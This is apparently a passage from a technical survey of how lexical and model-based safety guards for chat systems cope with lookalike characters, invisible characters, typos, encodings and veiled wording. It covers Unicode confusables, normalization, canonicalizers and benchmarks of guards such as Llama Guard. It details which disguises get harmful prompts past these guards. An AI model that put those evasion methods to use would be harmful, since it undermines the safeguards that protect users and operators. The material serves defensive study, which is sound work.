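The standard also sorts strings into six restriction levels, from strictest to loosest. A service that lets people choose usernames can set a level and refuse any name that falls into a looser one.

| Level | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII-Only | Unaccented Latin letters, digits and other ASCII characters | cocoa |
| Single Script | Any single-script string | какао |
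| Highly Restrictive | Also Latin with the scripts of Chinese, Japanese or Korean | Tシャツ |
| Moderately Restrictive | Also Latin with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic or Greek | ไทยTV |
| Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | Toys-Я-Us |
| Unrestricted | Also characters that are unsuitable for identifiers | I♥cocoa |

The fourth level excludes Cyrillic and Greek because so many of their letters look like Latin ones. Each level also accepts everything the levels above it accept.

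The scale is of little use for a whole chat message. A space is not an identifier character, so under the standard's security profile any sentence of two words is Unrestricted, the loosest level. A guard would have to split the message into words and rate each one, and even then a heart or a currency sign attached to a word would make that word Unrestricted. The rating could be one signal among several, but a guard that used it as a blocking rule would stop a great deal of normal writing.

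Some smaller checks are easier to apply to prose. The standard describes a test for numbers that mix digits from different systems, since the Bengali digit four (৪) looks like an 8. It also suggests forbidding more than four accents in a row, or the same accent twice in a row. These patterns are rare in ordinary text, so the checks should cause few false alarms, but they catch only a few disguises.

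### Four spellings of "Circle"

The Unicode Consortium uses several versions of the word "Circle" to illustrate mixed-script detection. Four of them show how the tests differ. Suppose the guard has the ordinary word "Circle" on its list and sees each of these spellings in a message:

| Spelling | Exact match after NFKC? | Same skeleton as "Circle"? | Flagged as mixed-script? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (plain Latin) | Yes | Yes | No |
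| Сirсlе (Latin and Cyrillic) | No | Yes | Yes |
| СігсӀе (all Cyrillic) | No | Yes | No |
| 𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 (mathematical letters) | Yes | Yes | No |

NFKC converts the mathematical version to ordinary Latin letters, since its characters are compatibility variants of them, but leaves the two spellings with Cyrillic letters unchanged. Mixed-script detection flags only the spelling that mixes scripts. The all-Cyrillic spelling uses a single script, and the mathematical letters belong to the Common category, which is compatible with any script. The all-Cyrillic spelling therefore goes undetected even when both tests are run. Restriction levels don't detect it either, although they do place the mathematical version on the loosest level, because the security profile excludes characters that NFKC would replace.

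Skeleton comparison matches all three disguises. Because the digit 1 and the letter l share a prototype, it would also match "Circ1e", which the other two tests miss.

The skeleton works only if "Circle" is on the list, because it must be compared with a known word to reveal a lookalike. NFKC and mixed-script detection don't need a list. NFKC produces readable text that any later guard can use, and mixed-script detection flags unusual words.

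A matching skeleton also doesn't prove that anyone disguised a word. The Russian interjection "ох" (roughly "oh") has the same skeleton as the English "ox", so a guard that blocked "ox" by appearance would also block ordinary Russian text containing "ох". The guard could reduce these false alarms by treating a match as conclusive only when the word mixes scripts, but it would then miss the all-Cyrillic "Circle". Both words are all-Cyrillic matches for English words, so only the surrounding text can distinguish the false alarm from the miss.

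### Where NFKC and the confusables table disagree

paultendo found 31 characters that NFKC maps to one Latin letter or digit and the confusables table maps to another: 16 styled forms of the capital I, seven styled zeros, seven styled ones and the long s (ſ), a form of s in old printing. These differences matter when running NFKC first and then comparing skeletons, which seems a natural combination because the tools fill each other's gaps.

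Unicode's confusables table and NFKC can correctly map the same character to different letters, because the table matches characters by shape and NFKC replaces them by identity. The long s (ſ) looks like an f, so the table maps it to f, but it is historically a form of s, so NFKC maps it to s. A mathematical bold capital I looks like a lowercase l in many fonts, so the table maps it to l, while NFKC maps it to a plain I.

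In practice, NFKC and the table conflict for only one of the 31 characters, the long s, whose skeleton depends on whether NFKC runs first. For the others, the order doesn't matter because the plain characters I, 0 and 1 also have entries in the table, with the prototypes l, O and l. If NFKC turns a bold I into a plain I, the skeleton algorithm then turns the plain I into an l, just as it would have done with the bold I. The same applies to the zeros and ones.

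The long s (ſ) can evade a guard whether or not the guard applies NFKC before computing the skeleton. If "sugar" is on the list and someone writes "ſugar", NFKC restores the word, but the skeleton without NFKC is "fugar", which matches nothing. If "coffee" is on the list and someone writes "coſſee", which looks nearly right, the skeleton without NFKC is "coffee", but applying NFKC first produces "cossee". To catch both spellings, a guard has to check both the NFKC form and the skeleton computed without NFKC.

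Capital letters cause more trouble than the long s because they are more common. Guards usually ignore case, but the result depends on whether they convert to lowercase before or after computing the skeleton. If they compute the skeleton first, "Ice" at the start of a sentence becomes "lce", and a guard with "ice" on its list misses a word that nobody disguised. Converting to lowercase first solves this, but it turns "Iatte", written with a capital I in place of the l, into "iatte", which no longer resembles "latte". Ergo's developers compute the skeleton first to preserve visual information. A guard for ordinary text must also catch "Ice", so it would need to compare each word both ways. Lowercase conversion also brings back the conflict over the 16 forms of I, since NFKC followed by lowercase gives i where the table gives l.

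In his first post, paultendo treated the 31 entries as useless because he assumed that NFKC would normally run before the table lookup. He then surveyed real systems and found that almost none run NFKC first. The library behind Chrome's check uses NFD, as the standard prescribes, and the Rust compiler uses NFC. A Python package that checks usernames looks up the raw characters without normalizing them. paultendo concluded that the entries are correct for all these systems and that developers need to match the table to the form of normalization they use.

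This point has caused confusion since at least 2013. In a mailing-list exchange quoted in *full-width Latin missing from confusables data* (Weber, 2013), Mark Davis explained that the table assumed software had already converted its input to NFKC or rejected anything else. Weber replied that the data seemed inconsistent with that. According to the current standard, NFKC variants are not a primary focus of the table, though it may include them. A guard that relies on skeletons alone may therefore miss some styled letters that NFKC would convert to ordinary ones.

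The list of 31 comes from Unicode 16 and covers only single characters that map to a Latin letter or digit. It was added in February 2026 to the Unicode Consortium's *Accumulated Feedback on PRI #540* (2026), which collects miscellaneous comments, so its inclusion does not mean that the Consortium agreed with the report. In May the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced "significant revisions" to the confusables data for Unicode 18, and the count may have changed since.

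### The limits of the confusables data

Two skeletons are either equal or unequal, so comparing them cannot capture degrees of resemblance. If X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X must match Z, even when X and Z look rather different. For example, the dotless Turkish letter ı looks the same as i when both carry an accent, so the table treats them as equivalent everywhere. The Turkish words "kır" (countryside) and "kir" (dirt) therefore have the same skeleton, although Turkish readers can tell them apart. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that the test is sometimes too inclusive for this reason. A measure of how similar two characters look would be more accurate, but it would need better data and far more computation.

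The data also depend on fonts and readers. The Consortium gathered candidate pairs from programs that searched fonts for identical shapes, from volunteers at technology companies and from native speakers of various languages. It then dropped pairs that were always distinct at common sizes, but kept some pairs that are confusable only in some fonts. Readers who don't know what an accent means in a language may overlook it.

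The table also has gaps because it can match a character with another character or with a sequence, but it can't match two sequences with each other. For example, the Tamil word *shri* has two four-code-point spellings that look identical on common platforms, and the table does not connect them. Freytag (2022), in *Proposal to Add Data for Pairs of Confusable sequences*, asked the Consortium to add such pairs, drawing on rules that language experts had written for domain names. The current standard still leaves the problem to software makers.

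The table is incomplete even for single characters. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo compared 23,317 characters with Latin letters in 230 fonts, using a numerical score of image similarity. The scan found 793 lookalikes from 96 scripts that the table lacked. Nearly half were plain vertical strokes from obscure scripts, which resemble little besides l or I, so the total overstates the gap. Unicode also keeps growing, and somebody has to check the new characters for resemblance. Version 18 adds 13,047, according to the Unicode Consortium's draft release notes, *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026).

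The confusables data keep changing. The Unicode Consortium's *UTC 189 Minutes* (2026) record that its technical committee ordered further additions in October 2026. The standard does not guarantee stability, so a character's prototype can change from one version to the next. Anyone who stores skeletons has to recompute them after every update, and two programs can compare skeletons only if both use the same version. The normalization forms are much more stable. Unicode guarantees that normalized text made of existing characters stays normalized in later versions, and the draft release notes report no significant change to the forms in version 18. A guard's owner can treat NFKC as fixed but needs to plan for updates to the confusables table.

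The table's purpose also limits its use for lexical guards. These guards face "gatekeeper-confusable" strings, which are meant to get past an automatic filter while people still recognize them, but Version 17 stated that data on such strings were "not currently a goal". Version 18 no longer contains that sentence, but its data collection still concentrates on characters that can appear in identifiers and on pairs that people could visually confuse. There is no reason for the table to list the digit 4 as a substitute for the letter a, for example.

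Skeletons are useful for comparing strings, but they are a poor replacement for the message a guard reads. The Unicode Consortium writes that they should "definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers", and the case against normalizing prose this way is even stronger. Lowercase "mocha with milk" would become "rnocha with rnilk", an account number ending in 10 would end in "lO", and the Russian word for sugar, сахар, would become "caxap", which means nothing in any language the guard is likely to support. A word list can cope with this because its entries are converted the same way, but a classifier trained on ordinary spelling would receive misspelled words even when the user had disguised nothing.

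## Normalizing ordinary text before a guard reads it

A skeleton can show that two words look alike, but a guard that classifies whole sentences needs readable text. A program called a canonicalizer produces this text by rewriting a message in ordinary spelling before a word list or classifier checks it. For example, it may replace lookalike letters, delete invisible characters and close up odd spacing.

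### Cleaning messages instead of checking names

A check on domain names or usernames can refuse anything unusual, because the applicant can pick another name. A canonicalizer has to return usable text for every message, including messages in languages its developers never considered. It also has to change letters more cautiously than the skeleton algorithm does, because its output goes to a classifier.

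A short, hand-picked table of lookalikes may therefore work better than Unicode's full one. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) compared the two tables on English text, using nine detectors that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a document. These detectors don't look for harm, but lookalike letters and invisible characters disrupt them much as they disrupt guards, by breaking words into unfamiliar tokens.

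The short table had 47 pairs, nearly all Cyrillic and Greek, and the full one had 1,861 pairs mapping to ASCII characters. The full table reversed 98% of the substituted letters and the short one 62%, yet detection recovered no better with the full table. The full table also changed 15% of the unaltered documents, against 3% for the short one. For example, it turned lookalikes of the capital I into a lowercase l. With the full table, four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more human writers' text, and with the short table none did. However, the short table had an advantage because it covered the letters used in the test's disguises, except for one Cyrillic lookalike of the capital I. Because of that omission, it restored only 31% of the disguised documents exactly.

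Normalization needs a table that maps lookalike letters to the letters they resemble, because NFKC does not replace letters from other scripts. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), lookalike letters got machine-written text past a detector 41% of the time, with or without NFKC.

### The order of the steps

Canonicalizers usually make several repairs in a row, and one repair can prepare the text for the next. Suppose one step replaces Cyrillic lookalikes with Latin letters and another shortens any run of three or more identical letters to one. Someone writes "cocоoоа", which ends in a Cyrillic о, a Latin o, another Cyrillic о and a Cyrillic а. If the replacement comes first, the word becomes "cocoooa" and then "cocoa", which the toy guard blocks. If the shortening comes first, it finds no run, because the neighboring letters have different code points. The replacement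 then produces "cocoooa", which isn't on the guard's list.

Accents raise a similar problem. The Chuvash language of Russia uses the letter ӑ, a Cyrillic а with a curved mark on top, and a table that lists only the plain а will miss it. The canonicalizer therefore has to split letters from their accents before it consults the table. If it removes accents only afterward, a Cyrillic а stays in the text. Unicode also has more than a dozen kinds of space, and NFKC turns most of them into the ordinary one, so it should run before any step that looks for ordinary spaces between letters.

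Web addresses, email addresses and numbers need protection before any of these steps, because turning digits back into the letters they resemble could change a price of 100 into "loo".

Published canonicalizers apply their steps in different orders. Shill and Nandi delete invisible characters, then replace lookalikes, then apply NFKC. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) replaces lookalikes first and deletes invisible characters last. Both orders work against simple disguises, where each step changes characters that the other steps ignore. The order matters when someone combines disguises, or when the canonicalizer also repairs spacing and repetition.

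### What cleaning recovers

The most direct evidence on normalizing text for a guard comes from Polish. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a small classifier that labels text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their canonicalizer, which needs no training, replaces Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes, closes up spaced-out words, shortens repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. They altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and ran the classifier on each version with and without canonicalization.

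F1 combines missed texts and false alarms into one score between 0 and 1, and macro F1 is the plain average over the five categories. The classifier's macro F1 was 0.496 on the original prompts and 0.405 on average over the six alterations. Canonicalizing the text recovered 0.069 of the roughly 0.09 lost. It also reduced the share of labels that differed from those on the unaltered prompts from 8.7% to 3.0%. Each prompt gets five labels, so an average alteration changed about 226 labels without canonicalizing and 78 with it.

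These numbers probably overstate how well the canonicalizer works, because it reversed alterations that Górski and colleagues had applied themselves. They call the test a "partly closed loop" and say it does not cover an attacker who adapts to the defense. The classifier had also been trained on three of the six alterations. The score is unstable because 97% of the prompts concern crime and the vulgar category has only a handful of examples. Every prompt was harmful, so the test can't show whether cleaning makes the classifier flag harmless messages more often.

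Tests on detectors of machine-written text offer larger samples and some idea of the mechanism. In Cui and colleagues' data, cleaning reduced the average length of documents with lookalike letters from 489 tokens to 327, and of documents with invisible characters from 506 to 279. Binoculars, a well-known detector, caught 75.5% of unaltered machine-written documents but at most 4.2% of those with either disguise. Cleaning raised detection to 56% for lookalike letters and 62% for invisible characters. It didn't help with synonyms or paraphrases, which contain no odd characters to repair. This kind of canonicalizer also doesn't decode messages written in a code.

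### Clean the message, not the training data

Even if cleaning helps a classifier read disguised text, cleaning its training examples too can backfire, as Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DeBERTa-ConPara* with another detector of machine-written text.

One of the detector's training sources, the RAID benchmark, contains each article in its original form and in altered versions. Some alterations only swap letters or add invisible characters and spaces. When the canonicalizer repairs these versions, they become identical to the original, and the usual removal of duplicates then deletes them. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, this left 1,223, a loss of 35%. The deleted texts would have taught the detector what disguised writing looks like.

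Mady and colleagues trained the detector on raw and on cleaned text, then tested each version on raw and on cleaned documents. The table gives the share of machine-written documents that each version caught, with the threshold set to flag 1% of human ones:

| | Tested on raw text | Tested on cleaned text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw text | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Trained on cleaned text | 79.5% | 94.5% |

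The detector performed poorly on disguised documents when it was trained on cleaned text but tested on raw text, because its training data contained no such disguises. It caught only 11% of documents with lookalike letters and 1% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these rates to 86% and 74%, and cleaning the test documents as well brought both to 97%, the same rate as for undisguised documents. On most other kinds of alteration, cleaning lowered the detection rate by about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

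The case against training on cleaned text is weaker if the detector always receives cleaned text. The gap is then only 2 points, while three training runs of a single configuration differed by more than 10 points. The detector trained on cleaned text also had fewer training examples, which could explain a small gap by itself. Still, training a guard on raw text is a sensible precaution, because no canonicalizer catches every disguise and the guard will sometimes receive text that is still disguised.

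### Restoring text with a language model

Tables of lookalike characters need constant updating. *The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) found new lookalikes every year from 2009 to 2022 in a collection of offensive tweets, so it uses language models to restore the text instead. In the indirect method, a program replaces every non-Latin character with an underscore, so that "cocоа" with two Cyrillic letters becomes "coc__", and the model fills in the blanks. In the direct method, the model receives the disguised text and identifies which characters to replace.

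Cooper and colleagues collected 2,433 disguised spellings from real tweets and inserted them into almost 30,000 ordinary ones, so that they had the correct text for each. They scored how similar each restored tweet was to its original, with 1 as the maximum. The disguised tweets scored 0.64 before any restoration, and applying NFKD, one of the normalization forms, lowered that to 0.62. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 0.91 with the indirect method and 0.96 with the direct one. On 700 tweets that real users had disguised, its scores fell to 0.75 and 0.89 respectively.

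A high similarity score does not prove that the important word was restored. By a simple measure that counts shared words, a message of twenty different words with one wrong still scores 0.95. If that is the word the guard needed to detect, the restoration has failed. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, both made this kind of error, sometimes putting asterisks in the swear words they were supposed to restore. With one set of examples in its instructions, Llama refused to process 95% of the tweets. The indirect method also works poorly when every letter of a word is a lookalike, since the model then receives only underscores for that word.

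Cooper and colleagues ran four hate-speech classifiers on the 700 real tweets. F1 scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.52 on the disguised versions, from 0.56 to 0.69 after direct restoration by GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.57 to 0.71 after people restored the tweets by hand. The model therefore did nearly as well as a person for this purpose, and newer models may do better.

However, the instruction to replace all non-Latin characters makes sense only for text that should be in Latin letters. This method also needs a language model to read every message, which removes the main reason to use a lexical guard. A developer who can run a model on every message could ask it to judge the message directly.

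### What cleaning does to other languages

An invisible character inside an English word is nearly always an accident or an attempt to disguise the word, but some other languages use invisible characters in their spelling. The zero-width non-joiner keeps two neighboring letters from connecting in scripts where they normally would. The Persian word نامه‌ای means "a letter" and has a non-joiner after its fourth character. Removing it produces نامهای, which means "names".

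Davis and Suignard give two more cases. In Malayalam, a language of southern India, the word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without a non-joiner. Sinhala uses the opposite character, the zero-width joiner, in the name Sri Lanka. People can still read the name without the space, but without the joiner the letters of "Sri" take a shape that Davis and Suignard consider unacceptable.

The Persian deletion matters most to a guard because it changes what the message means. The other two mainly change how a word looks, which a guard doesn't process. They still do harm if the cleaned text is passed to the main model or shown to the user, or if the guard was trained on the word with its joiner in place.

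The Persian problem is common but less serious than the example suggests. In a corpus of texts in Dari, the Afghan form of Persian, 38% of the responses contained a non-joiner, according to *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026). But Doostmohammadi, Nassajian and Rahimi observe in *Joint Persian Word Segmentation Correction and Zero-Width Non-Joiner Recognition Using BERT* (2020) that few people follow the official rules for it, even in formal writing. Informal writers often drop it or type a space, as *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (2025) shows with words such as "houses" and "I want". A Persian guard therefore has to match several spellings of the same word anyway. If it removes the non-joiner from both its word list and the message, it will probably gain more matches than it loses.

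Persian text can need cleaning even when nobody has disguised anything. The letter k has separate Arabic and Persian code points that look the same, and writers mix them. In the Dari project, a keyword search for education closures therefore found nothing, although 442 of the texts mentioned them, and it gave no error message. A guard's word list could fail in the same way. NFKC doesn't merge the two letters, so the canonicalizer needs its own rule for them. That rule has to depend on the language, because changing every k to the Persian form would misspell Arabic. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) cites studies in which standardizing such letters improved language models and machine translation.

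A canonicalizer can also delete joiners more selectively. Davis and Suignard describe a rule for identifiers that permits a non-joiner only in certain positions, such as between two letters that would otherwise connect. A canonicalizer could use the same test to remove the non-joiner from the middle of "cocoa" but keep it in the Persian word for "a letter". The rule isn't perfect, because in Tamil most of the sequences it permits look the same with or without the joiner.

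Mady and colleagues take the opposite approach and delete every invisible format character and every separate accent or mark. This does little harm in English, but in Spanish it turns "papá" (dad) into "papa" (potato). In Hindi, some vowels are marks attached to a consonant, so कुल ("total") becomes कल ("yesterday" or "tomorrow"). Mady and colleagues tested only English and leave open whether their cleaning works for other scripts.

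Replacing lookalike letters damages Russian text the most. A short table that covers only а, е, о, р, с and х turns "Я пью кофе с сахаром" ("I drink coffee with sugar") into "Я пью кoфe c caxapoм", which looks the same, but 9 of its 16 letters are now Latin. The canonicalizer has mixed scripts in a harmless Russian sentence, as an attacker does in an English one, and a classifier that knows Russian would receive the same kind of broken words. Replacing letters only in words that already mix scripts would leave this sentence intact but, as with skeleton matches, would miss an English word written entirely in Cyrillic letters.

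### Giving the guard its own copy

A developer can avoid part of this damage by giving the guard a cleaned copy of each message and the main model the original. Developers already do this in other kinds of text processing. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes the processing of a large collection of scanned books, uses a mild normalization for the published text and a harsher one to find duplicate passages. The harsher version loses information, so the software never stores it or shows it to users.

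With two copies, the main model can still distinguish between "a letter" and "names" in the Persian user's message, and it receives program code and formulas unchanged. This answers the worry that cleaning spoils the conversation well, but the guard still has to judge the Russian sentence with Latin letters in it. The guard may miss a harmful request in that form or flag a harmless one because the text looks strange.

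The two copies can also differ in meaning. The digit 1 can stand for an i or an l. If the canonicalizer always chooses i, it turns "mi1k" into "miik", and the guard finds nothing, while the main model may well read the original as "milk". Sending the cleaned copy to both the guard and the main model would remove the mismatch but bring back the damage to the conversation. The guard could instead check both copies and block the message if either looks harmful, but this would cause more false alarms.

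A guard can also treat the difference between the copies as evidence. Shill and Nandi mention a detector by Sai Teja and colleagues that cleans its input and gives a classifier the discrepancy between the raw and cleaned versions. A large difference is suspicious in an English message, but the Russian sentence about coffee would also show one, so a guard would have to know what is normal for each language.

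For English, the side effects seem to be small. When Cui and colleagues ran Binoculars on 7,521 human-written documents, it made seven false accusations with or without cleaning. Cleaning took 0.8 milliseconds per document. They warn, however, that a table applied everywhere will also rewrite characters in web addresses, code and people's names. English is the easiest case because ordinary English text contains few characters that a canonicalizer would change. A multilingual guard needs the same before-and-after count of false alarms in each language, especially Russian, Persian and others whose normal spelling uses characters that the canonicalizer replaces or deletes.

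## Misspelled, disguised and encoded words

A canonicalizer can use a table to replace Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble. But no table lists every misspelling, so even after cleaning, many messages contain words that were rare in the training data of both the guard and the main model. The guard and the main model must each infer what these words mean, and the main model is often better at it.

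### How a model reads a misspelled word

A typo can break a word into unfamiliar tokens, just as a Cyrillic lookalike can. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token. The misspelling "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to youth. In *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, one tokenizer splits the misspelling "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". Tokenizers that rely on whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those that use smaller pieces, because one wrong letter can turn a familiar token into an unfamiliar combination.

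Language models can often reassemble the word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied this process by splitting correctly spelled words, such as "table" into "ta" and "ble". In Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, reassembly happens mainly in the second of 32 layers. The layer's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, sends a signal from the first piece to the last. A small network in the same layer then combines the signal with the last piece to produce something close to the model's internal representation of the whole word.

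This doesn't always work. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted the same kind of next word as it did after the intact word, such as "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word.

Larger models are usually better at this. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave models exam questions one character at a time. On an easy set, accuracy fell by 24.5 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 points for one with 3 billion and 2.3 points for one with 7 billion. But Mistral 7B lost 58.4 points, so size is not the only factor. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the researchers removed the rebuilt words from a model's early layers, which suggests that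 models depend on recovering whole words rather than reasoning from the letters.

Tests with real typos show the same pattern. Tsuji and colleagues took word definitions that each model could match to the right word, then put one typo in each definition. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the smallest Gemma 2 model, 93% for the middle one and 95% for the largest. The models corrected for typos partly in their middle layers, where they use the wider context. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found a similar advantage for larger models across several languages.

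A classifier with 86 million parameters struggles with misspellings because it is small, but many guard models are as large as the models in these experiments. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Such a guard may well recognize the misspelled word and still misclassify the text, because it learned to identify harm from examples in ordinary spelling. High accuracy on clean text does not rule out this failure. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting user requests by purpose. The model with the highest accuracy on clean text lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as a newer model of the same size.

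### Reading a word or guessing it

A model can also recover a disguised word by guessing it from context. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) replaced some characters in homework questions with lookalikes to make chatbots answer wrongly. At first this hardly worked. ChatGPT and Gemini answered a classic question about rational and irrational numbers even when nearly every character was a lookalike and people found the text hard to read. When the researchers left out the word "rational", the models put it back without comment and still answered the question. The models seem to have recognized the question, which appears in many textbooks.

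Guessing failed when the altered character carried information that the rest of the text did not. For example, the researchers took a well-known puzzle about measuring out water with an 8-gallon jug and two smaller ones, and replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6. Gemini solved the puzzle for 8 gallons. Similar changes, averaging about three characters per question, produced wrong answers to all 69 questions in the main test. The test shows that models can fail this way but does not measure how often they would, because the researchers chose lookalikes that the models did not recognize and kept trying until an answer was wrong.

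A disguised word is easiest to recover when the rest of the sentence predicts it. Most models could fill in the missing word in "a mug of hot c_c_a with marshmallows". They are more likely to miss a disguised quantity or name if it is unusual, or to replace it with a more common one. The user then gets a fluent answer to a slightly different question, so fluency doesn't prove that the model understood the request.

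### Fifteen guards and four kinds of alteration

The broadest test of guards on altered spelling is *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, which Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in November 2025. They tested 13 open guard models, plus the general-purpose model Mistral 7B with two different sets of moderation instructions, for a total of 15. Each judged 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones in English, first in plain form and then with four kinds of alteration:

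- typos, with one in each keyword
- disguised keywords, for example with missing vowels, added punctuation or symbols in place of letters
- encoded text, using three well-known codes
- veiled wording, which expresses the request indirectly (unsafe prompts only)

Bassani and Sanchez wrote the veiled prompts by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning. The table gives ranges where it groups several guards or several versions of an alteration. "Worst case" means that a prompt counts as missed if any version of the alteration got it past the guard.

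| | Llama Guard 3 8B | Four Granite Guardian models | The other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe prompts missed** | | | |
| Plain | 1% | 0–1% | 0–28% |
| Typos, worst case | 20% | 0–5% | 24–56% |
| Disguised keywords, worst case | 32% | 0–7% | 30–69% |
| Encoded text, worst case | 100% | 43–100% | 50–100% |
| Veiled wording | 32% | 3–9% | 21–51% |
| **Safe prompts flagged** | | | |
| Plain | 0% | 1–3% | 0–1% |
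| Typos | 0–2% | 7–62% | 0–3% |
| Disguised keywords | 0–21% | 0–99% | 0–58% |
| Encoded text | 0–48% | 0–100% | 0–100% |

Llama Guard 3 8B deserves attention because it accounted for 56% of all guard model downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for open models, as of February 2025. It was nearly perfect on plain prompts but missed a fifth of them with the most effective typos and about a third with the most effective disguises. (The paper's text puts the second figure at 30%, but its table has 32%.)

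Encoded text got past nearly all the guards. For 12 of the 15, at least one of the three codes got every unsafe prompt through. Bassani and Sanchez think the guards' training data probably contained no such codes, since most of it comes from one collection of ordinary conversations.

Veiled wording got past Llama Guard 3 8B as often as disguised keywords did, even though it uses normal spelling and the guard was given only one version of each prompt. To catch it, the guard has to infer what an indirect phrase refers to, which is a different problem from reconstructing a disguised word.

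### Average and worst case

Suppose a guard judges *n* prompts in *k* altered versions each, and let m(i, j) be 1 if it misses prompt *i* in version *j* and 0 if it catches it. The average miss rate counts every version equally, while the worst case takes the most effective version of each prompt:

average = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ m(i, j)

worst case = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ m(i, j)

Llama Guard 3 8B missed between 6% and 13% of the unsafe prompts with the five kinds of typo, and between 2% and 22% with the six disguises. The average was 9% for both groups. The worst-case rates were much higher, at 20% for typos and 32% for disguises, because different alterations got different prompts through.

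The average better reflects accidental typos, or someone who picks one disguise without knowing the guard. The worst case reflects someone who tries every version until one gets through, which is realistic in a chat, where it is easy to try again. However, adding versions can raise the worst-case figure but not lower it, so a study that tests twenty disguises will tend to make a guard look weaker than a study that tests six.

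Bassani and Sanchez report worst cases only for unsafe prompts. Each of their false-alarm rates is for a single version, so comparing those rates directly with the worst cases would make the guards seem more permissive than they are.

### Odd spelling mistaken for harm

IBM's four Granite Guardian models missed almost no unsafe prompts with typos or disguised keywords, far fewer than the other guards. But they also flagged 92% to 99% of safe prompts when symbols or digits replaced letters (such as "c0c0a" for "cocoa"), compared with 1% to 3% in plain form.

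Subtracting the percentage of safe prompts a guard flags from the percentage of unsafe prompts it flags combines the two error rates into one score. A guard that ignores content and reacts only to spelling scores about zero. The Granite Guardian models scored 96 to 99 percentage points on plain text but only 1 to 8 with character substitutions, which means they could barely distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones. With the same substitutions, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of unsafe prompts and flagged 21% of safe ones, for a score of 69. It missed more unsafe prompts than any Granite Guardian model but was far better at distinguishing them from safe ones.

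False alarms on typos matter more in practice than those on disguised spellings such as "c0c0a", because typos are far more common in innocent messages. Granite Guardian models flagged between 7% and 62% of safe prompts with typos, depending on the model and the kind of typo. No other guard flagged more than 3%. A product that used one of the Granite Guardian models to block messages would regularly turn away fast typists, children, language learners and people with dyslexia. However, the test put an error in every keyword, which is more errors than most people make.

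The Granite Guardian models did not flag every unusual prompt. When the only change was added spaces within keywords, the two larger models caught at least 99% of the unsafe prompts and flagged at most 3% of the safe ones. They also did well on veiled prompts, which have normal spelling. They seem able to recognize harm, but they also seem to have learned to treat certain kinds of odd spelling as a sign of it. Their training data included attacks. If disguised spelling appeared there mostly in unsafe examples, a guard could learn to rely on it, much as other guards did with the word "ignore".

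Every guard had trouble telling safe from unsafe when the text was encoded. The same subtraction gives at most 28 points for any combination of guard and code, compared with 72 to 99 on plain text. Some guards flagged nearly everything in a particular code, and others flagged nothing.

The test used only 100 prompts, so a measured miss rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 29%. The unsafe prompts were blatant, and the guards might miss a larger share of subtler ones. All prompts were in English, the guards date from 2023 and 2024, and the test left out commercial moderation services. Bassani and Sanchez did not send the prompts to a main model, so they could not tell how many would have led to a harmful answer.

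### Newer guards

Guards have improved since then, but altered spelling still causes them to miss harmful prompts and flag harmless ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compared 15 guards, including several newer ones, on 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian prompts altered in eight ways, such as writing Russian in Latin letters, using the wrong keyboard layout or inserting symbols. The guards missed 13% to 41% of the harmful prompts and flagged 3% to 24% of the harmless ones.

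Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B did well on both counts, missing 8% of the harmful prompts in plain form and 15% after alteration, and flagging only 5% of the altered harmless ones. Meta's Llama Guard 4 missed 38% of the harmful prompts in plain form and 16% after alteration, but its false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 24%. Like the Granite Guardian models, it seems to have flagged some prompts because of their odd spelling. Part of the rise in false alarms may come from the choice of prompts, since the plain harmless set was larger and probably easier.

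Oblakov and colleagues also built one of the guards, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, and tried to prevent this problem by disguising both harmful and harmless training examples. The guard missed 13% of the altered harmful prompts and flagged 13% of the altered harmless ones. Over six rounds of added training data and one change of training method, lowering one error rate repeatedly raised the other. The guard has only 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger one might not face the same trade-off.

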